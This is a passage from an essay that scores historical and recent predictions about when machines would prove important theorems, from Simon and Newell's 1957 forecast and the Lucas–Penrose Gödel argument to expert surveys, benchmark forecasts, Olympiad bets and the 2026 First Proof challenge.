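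The Association for Human Mathematics came closer to a claim about capability in two phrases. It described the manuscripts as "purporting to contain solutions", which was fair one day after the release, when people had read very few of them. It also rejected OpenAI's assertion that the release "advances our subject". Whether that rejection denies anything about AI depends on what counts as an advance. The Association holds that mathematical progress requires human expertise, so a correct proof that nobody understands would not be enough. Even by that standard the rejection was premature, because specialists had only just begun trying to understand the proofs. Moshkovitz, for one, told Aaronson that there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens", meaning the AI systems.

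The statement is weakest where it relies on OpenAI's reputation. It begins by mentioning lawsuits accusing the company of plagiarism and copyright infringement. The lawsuits may bear on who deserves credit for the results, but they are hardly evidence about whether the proofs are correct.

It has better support for accusing OpenAI of ignoring its own advisers. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence formed after OpenAI approached some of its members about setting up an advisory board. The group has nine members, including Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. According to the association, the group opened its first statement by saying that AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models.

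The advisers had faced suspicion about their motives. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, complained of a "torrent of misinformation" and explained that the members were unpaid and independent of OpenAI. But Aaronson wrote that OpenAI had released the results on the group's recommendation, so mathematicians who opposed the release had reason to question the group's advice, whatever its members' motives.

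The association's statement came from its communications working group, and it can't show what each of the 808 members believes about AI. Some may think the proofs are mostly wrong, and others may have joined because they expect the proofs to be right. To show that a member was in denial, a critic would need to ask them about a particular proof and find that they rejected evidence they would accept from a human colleague.

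## Predictions of machine mathematics, 1950 to 2015

Dated predictions are easier to check than motives. Since the 1950s, people have been predicting what machines would do in mathematics, and the earliest predictions were much too optimistic.

### Ten years to an important theorem

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" within ten years. He was also speaking for his colleague Allen Newell, and the speech appeared in print as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). By the same deadline they expected a computer to be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and to write music that critics would take seriously. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about them. (Boston Review misreports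 this last prediction as one about psychotherapy.)

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon's admission that successful programs of the kind he had in mind were "still very few". His best example was the Logic Theorist, which he had written with Newell and Cliff Shaw. It worked backward from the statement it had to prove, looking for axioms or earlier theorems that implied it, and used rules of thumb to skip unpromising routes. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, and one of its proofs was shorter than theirs.

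None of these theorems was new, and they came from an unusually easy part of mathematics. Anyone can settle a statement in this kind of logic by listing every combination of true and false for its parts. No such mechanical method exists for most of mathematics, so success in elementary logic was weak evidence about the rest. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all of the book's 200 or so theorems of this type in a few minutes. That didn't bother Simon and Newell much, because they wanted a program that solved problems the way people do, in order to explain human problem solving (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958, *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*).

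No machine had produced an important theorem by November 1967. The closest was a lemma about lattices, a kind of ordered structure, that a program called SAM had helped to find in 1966. Simon had already made a bolder prediction in 1965, writing that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

### Four colors and Robbins algebras

Simon and Newell's prediction that a machine would discover an important theorem came true 9, 29 or 58 years late, depending on how "discover" and "important" are defined.

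In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. They showed that a smallest map needing five colors would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used 1,200 hours of computer time to show that any map needing five colors and containing one of those arrangements could be reduced to a smaller map that also needed five. So there could be no smallest map needing five colors, which means that no map needs five.

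The four color theorem was important, but many mathematicians disliked its computer-assisted proof. Boston Review quotes Frank Bonsall's complaint that mathematicians could not achieve "our own personal understanding" of an argument if part of it was hidden in a box. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko thought that accepting the proof meant changing what "proof" means. In 2005 Georges Gonthier produced a version that a proof assistant could check, which answered doubts about correctness but not Bonsall's complaint.

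Appel and Haken worked out the strategy for proving the four color theorem. The computer helped with the proof but didn't discover it. This is a better reason to reject the theorem as a fulfillment of Simon and Newell's prediction than the points above, which don't count against it.

Twenty years later a computer did discover one. In 1933 Herbert Robbins had asked whether a short set of rules was enough to generate the whole of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Writing + for "or" and n for "not", his rules were that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter, and that

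n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Every Boolean algebra obeys these rules, and Robbins asked whether anything else does. The logician Alfred Tarski worked on the problem but couldn't solve it. In October 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that only Boolean algebras obey the rules, after running for about eight days. The proof was short enough for people to check by hand.

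*Accepted proofs* (2023) distinguishes computer-assisted proofs from computer-generated ones. The Robbins proof can reasonably be called computer-generated, although people had helped by showing that deriving a simpler equation would be enough. A larger limitation was that few mathematicians outside logic cared about the problem, and the program's method of rewriting equations wasn't much use elsewhere. Timothy Gowers called the proof a notable success in a lecture abstract, *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?*, but described progress in general as disappointing because many problems that an averagely good undergraduate could solve were far beyond the best programs.

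The Leibniz Prize, which the Fredkin Foundation established in the 1980s, set a stricter standard long before anyone could meet it. According to Columbia University's *Can mathematics be done by machine?*, the prize was for a "substantial" theorem in which a computer had played a major role. The result had to be a candidate for an American Mathematical Society prize or a Fields Medal, and the computer's part could not be "mere auxiliary". Deep Blue's designers won a $100,000 Fredkin prize for chess in 1997, while the theorem prize lost its funding. In 2019 the AI researcher Raj Reddy still listed a major mathematical result by AI among the field's unfinished challenges. The unit distance disproof of May 2026 comfortably met the Leibniz standard, more than 58 years after Simon and Newell's deadline.

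### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Some philosophers thought these predictions would not come true by any deadline. They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It covers any consistent system of axioms and rules that a machine could apply and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". Because the system is consistent, it can't prove the statement, so the statement is true.

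In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, Alan Turing discussed what he called the mathematical objection, that for any particular machine there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. Turing accepted this but pointed out that nobody had proved that human minds are free of similar limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who finds a question one machine can't answer correctly has beaten only that machine, since another might get it right.

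The Oxford philosopher John Lucas revived the objection in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). He argued that no machine could match everything a human mathematician can establish, because any machine's output is the output of some formal system. That system has a Gödel statement that the machine can't prove, but the mathematician can see that it is true. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the physicist Roger Penrose used a similar argument to conclude that mathematical insight isn't computation. He suggested that the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate, possibly involving quantum gravity.

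The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam had given in 1960, disputes the claim that the mathematician can see that the statement is true. Gödel proved only that it is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician must also know that the system is consistent. If the system contains everything she would ever accept as proved, she must know that she will never contradict herself. Mathematicians have wrongly believed that a system was consistent before. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system that Gottlob Frege had spent years building as a foundation for arithmetic.

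Lucas replied that people withdraw one of their beliefs when they notice a contradiction, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. This distinguishes people from formal systems, but it doesn't seem to distinguish them from machines, because a program can also withdraw a claim when it finds a mistake. Penrose's later version, from 1994, concluded more narrowly that mathematicians don't find truths by a procedure they can know to be sound. His critics could accept this and still think that people are machines that either make mistakes or can't verify their own soundness. Gödel had been more cautious in 1951, when he argued that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems no human could ever solve. He preferred the first possibility but didn't claim to have proved it.

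Working mathematicians have mostly been untroubled by Gödel's incompleteness theorem. *Machine-Learning Mathematical Structures* (2021) notes that undecidable statements have never stopped them from looking for provable ones. In *The future of proof*, Freiberger and Thomas (2015) observed that the theorem limits machine mathematicians no more than it limits human ones.

The proofs of 2026 refute the popular version of Lucas's argument, in which Gödel's theorem keeps machines from doing difficult or creative mathematics. They do not refute his own argument, which was about what machines can do in principle. Lean's rules are themselves a formal system, so Lucas would have agreed that a machine could prove any theorem with a Lean certificate, and he could have read about the Riemann hypothesis without changing his mind.

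Computers have now solved several problems that had defeated the most insightful mathematicians, which is also some evidence against Penrose. If human insight depended on physics that no computer could simulate, we would expect computers to do worst on such problems. Penrose could answer that a machine solves them by some other method, without understanding anything, but he would then have to explain why that method works so well.

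### Mathematicians who expected to be replaced

Paul Cohen, who won a Fields Medal for his work in logic, is the most eminent early believer in machine mathematics, but the evidence for what he said is thin. *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?* (Harris, 2021) quotes Reuben Hersh's 2016 recollection that Cohen had "enraged" him forty years earlier by predicting that computers would replace mathematicians "at some unspecified future time". Quanta Magazine's *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?* presents the last phrase as Cohen's own, but the words are Hersh's.

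Cohen was bold to say this in the 1970s, when the best programs could do very little. But he gave no date, so his prediction can't be proved wrong, and he gets credit only for the direction. Michael Harris objects on other grounds in *Do Mathematicians Have Responsibilities?*, where he argues that Cohen's main mistake was to treat mathematical research as a job to get done by whatever means. This objection is compatible with expecting computers to prove theorems.

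Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University was more specific, and he had a working example. In the 1990s he and Herbert Wilf developed a method by which a computer can prove a large class of formulas for sums. One of the simplest says that the binomial coefficients C(n, k), divided by 2ⁿ, add up to 1 for every n. Call each term F(n, k). The computer looks for a companion function G such that

F(n + 1, k) − F(n, k) = G(n, k + 1) − G(n, k)

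Here G(n, k) = −C(n, k − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹ works, as a little algebra shows. When we add up the right-hand side over all k, neighboring terms cancel and leave zero. The original sum therefore doesn't change when n increases by 1. It equals 1 when n is 0, so it always equals 1. A program now finds G for formulas of this kind, each of which once took human ingenuity to prove.

Zeilberger lists his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, and for decades he has posted numbered "Opinions" on his website urging colleagues to teach computers mathematics. His *WZ Theory, Chapter II* (1998) predicted that computers would do all the "serious" mathematics and that human mathematics would become a sport. He also collected his colleagues' dismissals, including Gian-Carlo Rota's remark that computers only speed up "what we already know how to do slower". In 2009, he and Luis Medina wrote in *An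 Experimental Mathematics Perspective on the Old, and still Open, Question* that computers were beginning to crunch ideas as well as numbers and symbols.

Zeilberger said in a 2013 interview that computers would easily do most of what human mathematicians do within 20 or 30 years. That puts the deadline between 2033 and 2043, which looks reasonable given the events of 2026. His 1993 forecast looks worse. He imagined a paper from about 2100 announcing that Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, was true with probability above 0.99999, and that certainty would cost $10 billion. He was right that proofs would have a price, as Aaronson's estimate of $15 million for one of OpenAI's proofs shows. But he expected mathematicians to give up certainty because of its cost, which AI has so far greatly reduced.

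Timothy Gowers made the most detailed forecast, in his essay "Rough Structure and Classification" (2000). In a section titled "Will Mathematics Exist in 2099?", he imagined a conversation between a mathematician and a computer "in two to three decades' time". The computer is very helpful but does nothing "particularly clever" (quoted in Kontorovich, 2025, *The Shape of Math To Come*). Gowers looked forward to a golden age in which computers would be useful assistants and people would still supply the deep insights. He thought a mathematician's work would eventually be "to learn how to use theorem-proving machines effectively". In *About the title*, owl-sowa (2013) quotes that line with horror.

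The helpful assistant arrived when predicted. Kontorovich wrote in October 2025 that the imagined dialogue was "eerily similar" to the conversations many mathematicians were having with chatbots. In April 2026, *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs* said that the golden age was beginning, after computers had automated essentially all the tedious parts of a research project. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture came a month later, and it wasn't tedious work. Gowers had told Quanta Magazine that the golden age, with people doing "all the fun parts", would probably be very short.

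He was too cautious about the final stage. In 2000 he allowed a century for it, and in 2015 he still thought there was a good chance that computers would replace human mathematicians by the end of the century. By 2017 he had shortened his estimate. The abstract of *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* says that computers would probably surpass humans at finding proofs "within a small number of decades". It is too early to say that they have done so across all of mathematics, but few people now expect it to take until 2099.

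Gowers was also wrong about how it would happen. He wanted to work out how people find proofs and program that method, without having the machine learn from examples. Azerbayev (2022), in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*, doubted that this could work because the human method is probably too complicated to write down, as seems to be true of playing Go well. The systems that succeeded in 2026 were language models, which learn from examples. A person can be right about what machines will do but wrong about how they will do it, so a skeptic who shows that a particular method won't work has not shown that machines will fail.

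The anonymous mathematician who blogs as owl-sowa, Gowers's fiercest critic, thought computers might eventually beat people at "Hungarian-style combinatorics", the tradition of Paul Erdős, by searching almost exhaustively for proofs. But owl-sowa didn't believe computers could do "real mathematics", and gave topology as the best example of it. The claim about combinatorics holds up rather well, since the breakthrough of May 2026 was on one of Erdős's problems, although the model solved it with algebraic number theory and not by exhaustive search. Owl-sowa was wrong about topology, where a model settled one of the main open problems in December 2026.

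### The size of the errors

| Predictor | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, without the title | 30 years too early |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Robbins problem in 1996, on a generous reading; unit distance disproof in 2026, on a strict one | 29 or 58 years too early |
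| Lucas, 1961, and Penrose, 1989 | No machine can match the mathematical mind | Never | No theorem can settle it | No score possible |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can | 1985 | Not yet | At least 41 years too early |
| Cohen, 1970s | Computers will replace mathematicians | None | Not yet | No score possible |
| Gowers, 2000 | Computers will be helpful research assistants | 2020 to 2030 | By 2025 | None |
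| Gowers, 2000 | Mathematicians will mainly operate theorem-proving machines | About 2099 | Not yet, but well advanced | Probably decades too late |
| owl-sowa, 2013 | Computers cannot do "real mathematics" such as topology | Never | Four-dimensional Poincaré disproof in 2026 | Wrong after 13 years |
| Zeilberger, 2013 | Computers will easily do most of what mathematicians do | 2033 to 2043 | Not yet, but plausible | None so far |

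Read strictly, the AI founders' prediction about machine mathematics was wrong by more than half a century, even though they were better placed to make it than any of their other predictions, having written the leading theorem-proving program themselves. This gave later skeptics a fair reason for doubt, and critics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the mathematician James Lighthill argued effectively from the field's unmet promises.

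Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for events that haven't happened yet, gives a rough idea of how much doubt the record justified. After n years without a success, it puts the probability of one in the next m years at

m / (n + m + 1)

By the end of 2015, 58 years after Simon's speech, no machine had produced a theorem that met the strict standard. Someone who knew only this would have put the probability of a machine producing one by the end of 2026 at 11/70, or about 16%. A skeptic who said 10% or 20% in 2015 was being sensible, but saying it would never happen went far beyond the evidence, because the failed predictions showed only that Simon and Newell were bad at guessing dates.

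## Predictions of machine mathematics, 2016 to 2026

Simon and Newell expected machines to produce important theorems decades earlier than they did. Since 2016, most people who have made numerical forecasts about machine mathematics have expected progress to come later than it did. These forecasts are easier to score than the older ones because they include dates, probabilities and exact wording.

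### Surveys of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. One question was when AI would "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, including choosing which theorems to prove. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 43.4 years, in about 2060. Another question was when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates. That forecast reached 50% after 33.8 years, in about 2050. Only 31 people answered the research question, and 45 answered the Putnam question. The researchers expected AI to beat people at every task within 45 years, so they apparently thought mathematical research would be one of the last tasks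 AI would master.

In October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked a much larger group of 2,778 researchers the same questions for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They also asked when AI could solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, "without more input from humans".

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2023 | Outcome |
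|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | By 2033 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which to prove | 2060 | 2045 | Roughly met in 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Not asked | 2050 | 2026 |

The Putnam forecast is the easiest to check. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human scored 90. The 2016 forecast had put this achievement about 25 years too late.

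The theorem forecast is harder to judge. OpenAI's October 2026 release shows a model proving publishable theorems in bulk, but people had chosen the problems. But the survey's standard was lenient. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to. A laboratory that can settle hundreds of open problems could very likely also get a model to propose some decent ones within a year. Even if that took until 2030, the forecasts would still have been 30 and 15 years too late.

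The Riemann hypothesis doesn't count for the last row, because Levent Alpöge guided Claude for months. The Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 is a better candidate. OpenAI solved only the version with an external force, and said it would not claim the prize. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, said three days later that the problem "has apparently been settled".

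How much the model relied on human work is in dispute. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes related work, with a Lean proof, that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had finished in August. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI's run followed their program, while Alpöge thought the proof looked more like a different one of theirs. A strict scorer could therefore reject the Navier–Stokes result and count the four-dimensional Poincaré disproof in December instead, which would change the 24-year error by three months.

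ChatGPT seems to have made these researchers more optimistic about AI in general but not about mathematics. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, their forecast for AI beating people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The estimated change for publishable theorems was about a month, with a margin of seven years either way. The combined forecasts also had AI beating people at every task three years before it solved a Millennium Prize Problem. This suggests that the exact years shouldn't be taken too seriously, although it isn't quite a contradiction, since people can't solve those problems on demand either and different researchers answered each question. The wording of a question also mattered a great deal. Respondents who had to name a year for AI beating people at every task gave a median of 17 years, while those who had to give probabilities for fixed years gave 34.

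A median date that is decades off also sounds worse than it is, because a median of 2060 leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date. If an event is equally likely every year and has a median of m years, the probability that it happens within t years is

1 − 2^(−t/m)

On this assumption, the 2016 forecast implied about a 15% chance of publishable machine theorems by mid-2026. The 2023 forecasts implied about 9% for the theorems and 7% for a Millennium problem within three years. (The formula probably overestimates the chances slightly, since it would give 13% for AI beating people at every task within nine years, while the researchers of 2016 gave 10%.) What happened should therefore have surprised the forecasters, though they hadn't ruled it out.

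AI researchers also did not underestimate progress on every task. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compared 18 tasks across the surveys and found that later respondents gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of them. Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* gave the first survey's milestone forecasts a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), only slightly better than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

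The best early forecast may have been one that people took for a joke. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy pointed out that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should overtake people at proving theorems by 2030. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), listeners assumed he wasn't serious because he had only two data points, but his date now looks conservative. They were right to doubt his method, because two data points are too few for a reliable forecast. Still, his date was much closer than the forecasts of the thousands of researchers in the surveys.

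### The MATH benchmark

Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley helped create MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests. In August 2021, the best AI system answered 6.9% of the problems correctly. At least one person told the group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. The group had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got bigger, and expected that large gains would require new algorithms.

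That summer Steinhardt paid for forecasts on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accuracy. They predicted 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high.

The score in June 2022 was 50.3%. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters had considered a score this high very unlikely, and that AI had made nearly as much progress in ten months as they had expected in four years. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, but overestimated it on a test of whether image recognition holds up against deliberate tampering.

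Steinhardt had some evidence that neither low effort by the forecasters nor the platform's limits on their answers explained the miss. He had paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026, without those limits. The 50.3% already reached was at about their 75th percentile for that year. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record who had published his own prediction for 2022, commented that the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the platform's limits. Steinhardt thought the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse, because even he had found the forecasts too bold, and he was more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues.

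The size of the forecasters' error for 2022 depended on chance timing. Google released Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If Google had released it a day later, the record at closing would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been slightly too high. The forecast for June 2023 would still have been far too low, because the forecasters predicted 21% and the score was 69.6%.

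Steinhardt's own forecast for 2023, made shortly after he saw the Minerva result, was good. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that the actual result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile, so his median forecast was slightly too high. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had made nearly the same forecast. Steinhardt also reviewed his published reasons to check whether he had been right by luck. He had identified most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that a larger model usually trains on more data as well.

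### Olympiad gold

In February 2022 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, recorded their odds that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They had been arguing about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden leaps, and wanted a prediction they disagreed on. Christiano said at most 8%, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, at the last contest the prediction covered.

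Yudkowsky had given this outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so it favors him by a likelihood ratio of 2, which is modest evidence. Both had thought it probably wouldn't happen. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem by 2025, and both gold-medal systems failed to solve that year's sixth problem, which is usually the hardest.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked many more people. From June to October 2022, it brought together 169 superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts, and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war. (Its organizers also wanted to see whether the two groups could persuade each other.) The superforecasters gave Olympiad gold by 2025 a probability of 2.3%, and the domain experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters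 get right and wrong*. Since the event happened, it counts as 1, and the Brier scores are:

- superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955
- domain experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835

The worst possible score is 1, so the superforecasters and the experts both did very badly on this question. Saying 50% would have scored far better here, but someone who always says 50% will score badly on the many unlikely events that don't happen, where the superforecasters would score close to 0. If AI had missed the gold medal, for example, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007.

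The experts gave the result a probability of 8.6%, 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be the better guide to AI mathematics should therefore have raised the probability that the experts were better to about 79%. That still leaves plenty of room for doubt. Even for perfectly calibrated forecasters, about one in 43 of the events they call 2.3% likely will happen. The tournament had 172 questions, so at least one such surprise was likely.

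The Olympiad was not the only AI question on which the experts did better.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

All four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, so they aren't independent. Multiplying their ratios would give about 65, which would nearly settle the matter, but it would repeat the mistake of treating ten announcements from the same company as ten pieces of evidence. The right figure is between 4 and 65, and probably much closer to 4.

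The tournament's other results are a reason not to read too much into this. The institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups were about equally accurate on them. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

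The climate questions suggest one reason why the experts' advantage in AI didn't carry over. Experts in both fields expected more of the technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. Both groups expected too much of green technology. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The record therefore doesn't show that experts are better forecasters in general, though it does show that superforecasters underestimated AI progress.

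Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and continuing the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have worked very badly for AI benchmarks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat continuing the trend.

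People who were right about the Olympiad do not necessarily deserve more authority on larger questions, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks, with the accurate forecasters neither more nor less worried than the rest.

Forecasts of Olympiad gold improved slowly as the event approached. When the MATH score jumped in June 2022, a reader commented on Steinhardt's post that the Metaculus forecast for Olympiad gold had hardly moved. In July 2024 a DeepMind system earned 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score. By February 2025, Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) had a median date of April 2026, with a 50% chance that it would happen between February 2025 and March 2028. This was a good forecast, since DeepSeekMath-V2,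 which anyone can download, reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems in November 2025, although the problems had been public for four months. But these forecasters, unlike the members of the 2022 tournament, had already seen a machine reach a silver-medal score.

### Why some one-year forecasts were accurate

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress that year, and 421 took part. One question was about the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%, according to an analysis of the survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

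Most of these forecasters had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. This group, with its very high expectations of AI, made an almost perfect forecast of AI's progress in mathematics, a little over two years after the tournament's superforecasters had greatly underestimated it.

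One obvious explanation is that errors have less time to grow in a year. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every year and a forecaster expects it to grow by only 50% a year. The forecast will be 25% too low after one year and too low by a factor of 13 after nine. The same forecaster will therefore look much better informed in a one-year contest than in a long one.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the Hypermind forecast of 12.7% for the MATH score in 2022 was also made only about a year ahead, and it was one of the worst. It differs from the accurate forecasts in the timing of the big jump. Minerva took the record from about 7% to 50% some ten months after Hypermind's forecasters made their prediction, within the period they were forecasting. Steinhardt made his forecast just after that jump, and the score then rose by a further 19 points. Many of the AI Digest forecasters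 had already seen o3 take the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, and the score rose by 17 points over the following year. Three cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that people can forecast the year after a jump quite well, but not a year that contains one. A period of several years will probably contain at least one jump, which may be why the longer forecasts were so consistently low.

Up-to-date information also helped. Early in the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, although Minerva had reached 50.3% at about the same time. Steinhardt suggested that the AI experts may have done better on this question simply because they had already heard about Minerva. The superforecasters later raised their estimates substantially.

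Luck also played a part, since nobody can reliably forecast a benchmark to within one percentage point. The same 421 people predicted a score of 62% on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the result was 82%. On a set of programming tasks, they predicted 88% and the result was 81%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters had been mostly right about benchmarks but much less reliable about AI's effects on the world. Those who expected AI to surpass people by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

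Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, published her forecasts for 2026 in January. She gave an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad, and a 20% chance that it would write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In July, several AI systems earned perfect scores at the Olympiad. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, but people told her it still couldn't explain its research well enough to write the paper alone. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she decided that AI had beaten her second forecast "in spirit".

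Her Brier scores would then be 0.04 for the Olympiad and 0.64 for the paper. Two questions are too few to say whether her 20% was a mistake. But she made forecasts in four other areas, and mathematics was the only area where AI had clearly exceeded her expectations. AI was still far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests, to which she had also given 20%. She follows AI trends for a living and had done very well the year before, but she still seems to have been too cautious about mathematics seven months ahead.

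### First Proof and a bet on research papers

Contest problems and benchmarks only partly measure the ability to do research. In early 2026, a team of 11 set a more realistic test, called First Proof. They took ten lemmas, small results that mathematicians prove on the way to larger ones, from their own unreleased papers, so no solutions were available online. They gave AI companies and anyone else a week to prove the lemmas.

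*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reported the results in March. OpenAI's model seemed to have five proofs right and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, though the experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's. Each solved problems that the other couldn't, and together they solved as many as eight, at least in part. In the team's own tests, the best publicly available models had proved only two of the lemmas. During the week, amateurs and professionals who set up groups of models to check one another's work added just one more.

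In March 2026, a person could truthfully say that AI had solved two, three, five, six or eight of the ten problems. A mathematician with an ordinary subscription could get two solved, while the leading companies could solve eight between them. Many arguments about AI capability arise because people quote different figures from this list.

The eight answers may have involved some human help. Google said that nobody had intervened, but the First Proof team couldn't check this, so in the second round it required companies to let it run their models directly. The answers were also very hard to mark. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Howlett that the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with the correct proofs. The bad proofs cited known theorems as if they were stronger than they are, or had a fatal mistake buried in a tedious calculation.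 According to "anon", a commenter on Aaronson's blog, a publicly available model solved as many as five of the ten problems in the second round.

Litt said the models had done better than he expected. In March 2025 he had bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to produce, on its own, papers as good as the best few published in 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt offered three-to-one odds, which would lose him money on average unless he was at least 75% likely to win, so he presumably gave AI no more than a 25% chance. In a February 2026 essay, he wrote that he now expected to lose the bet.

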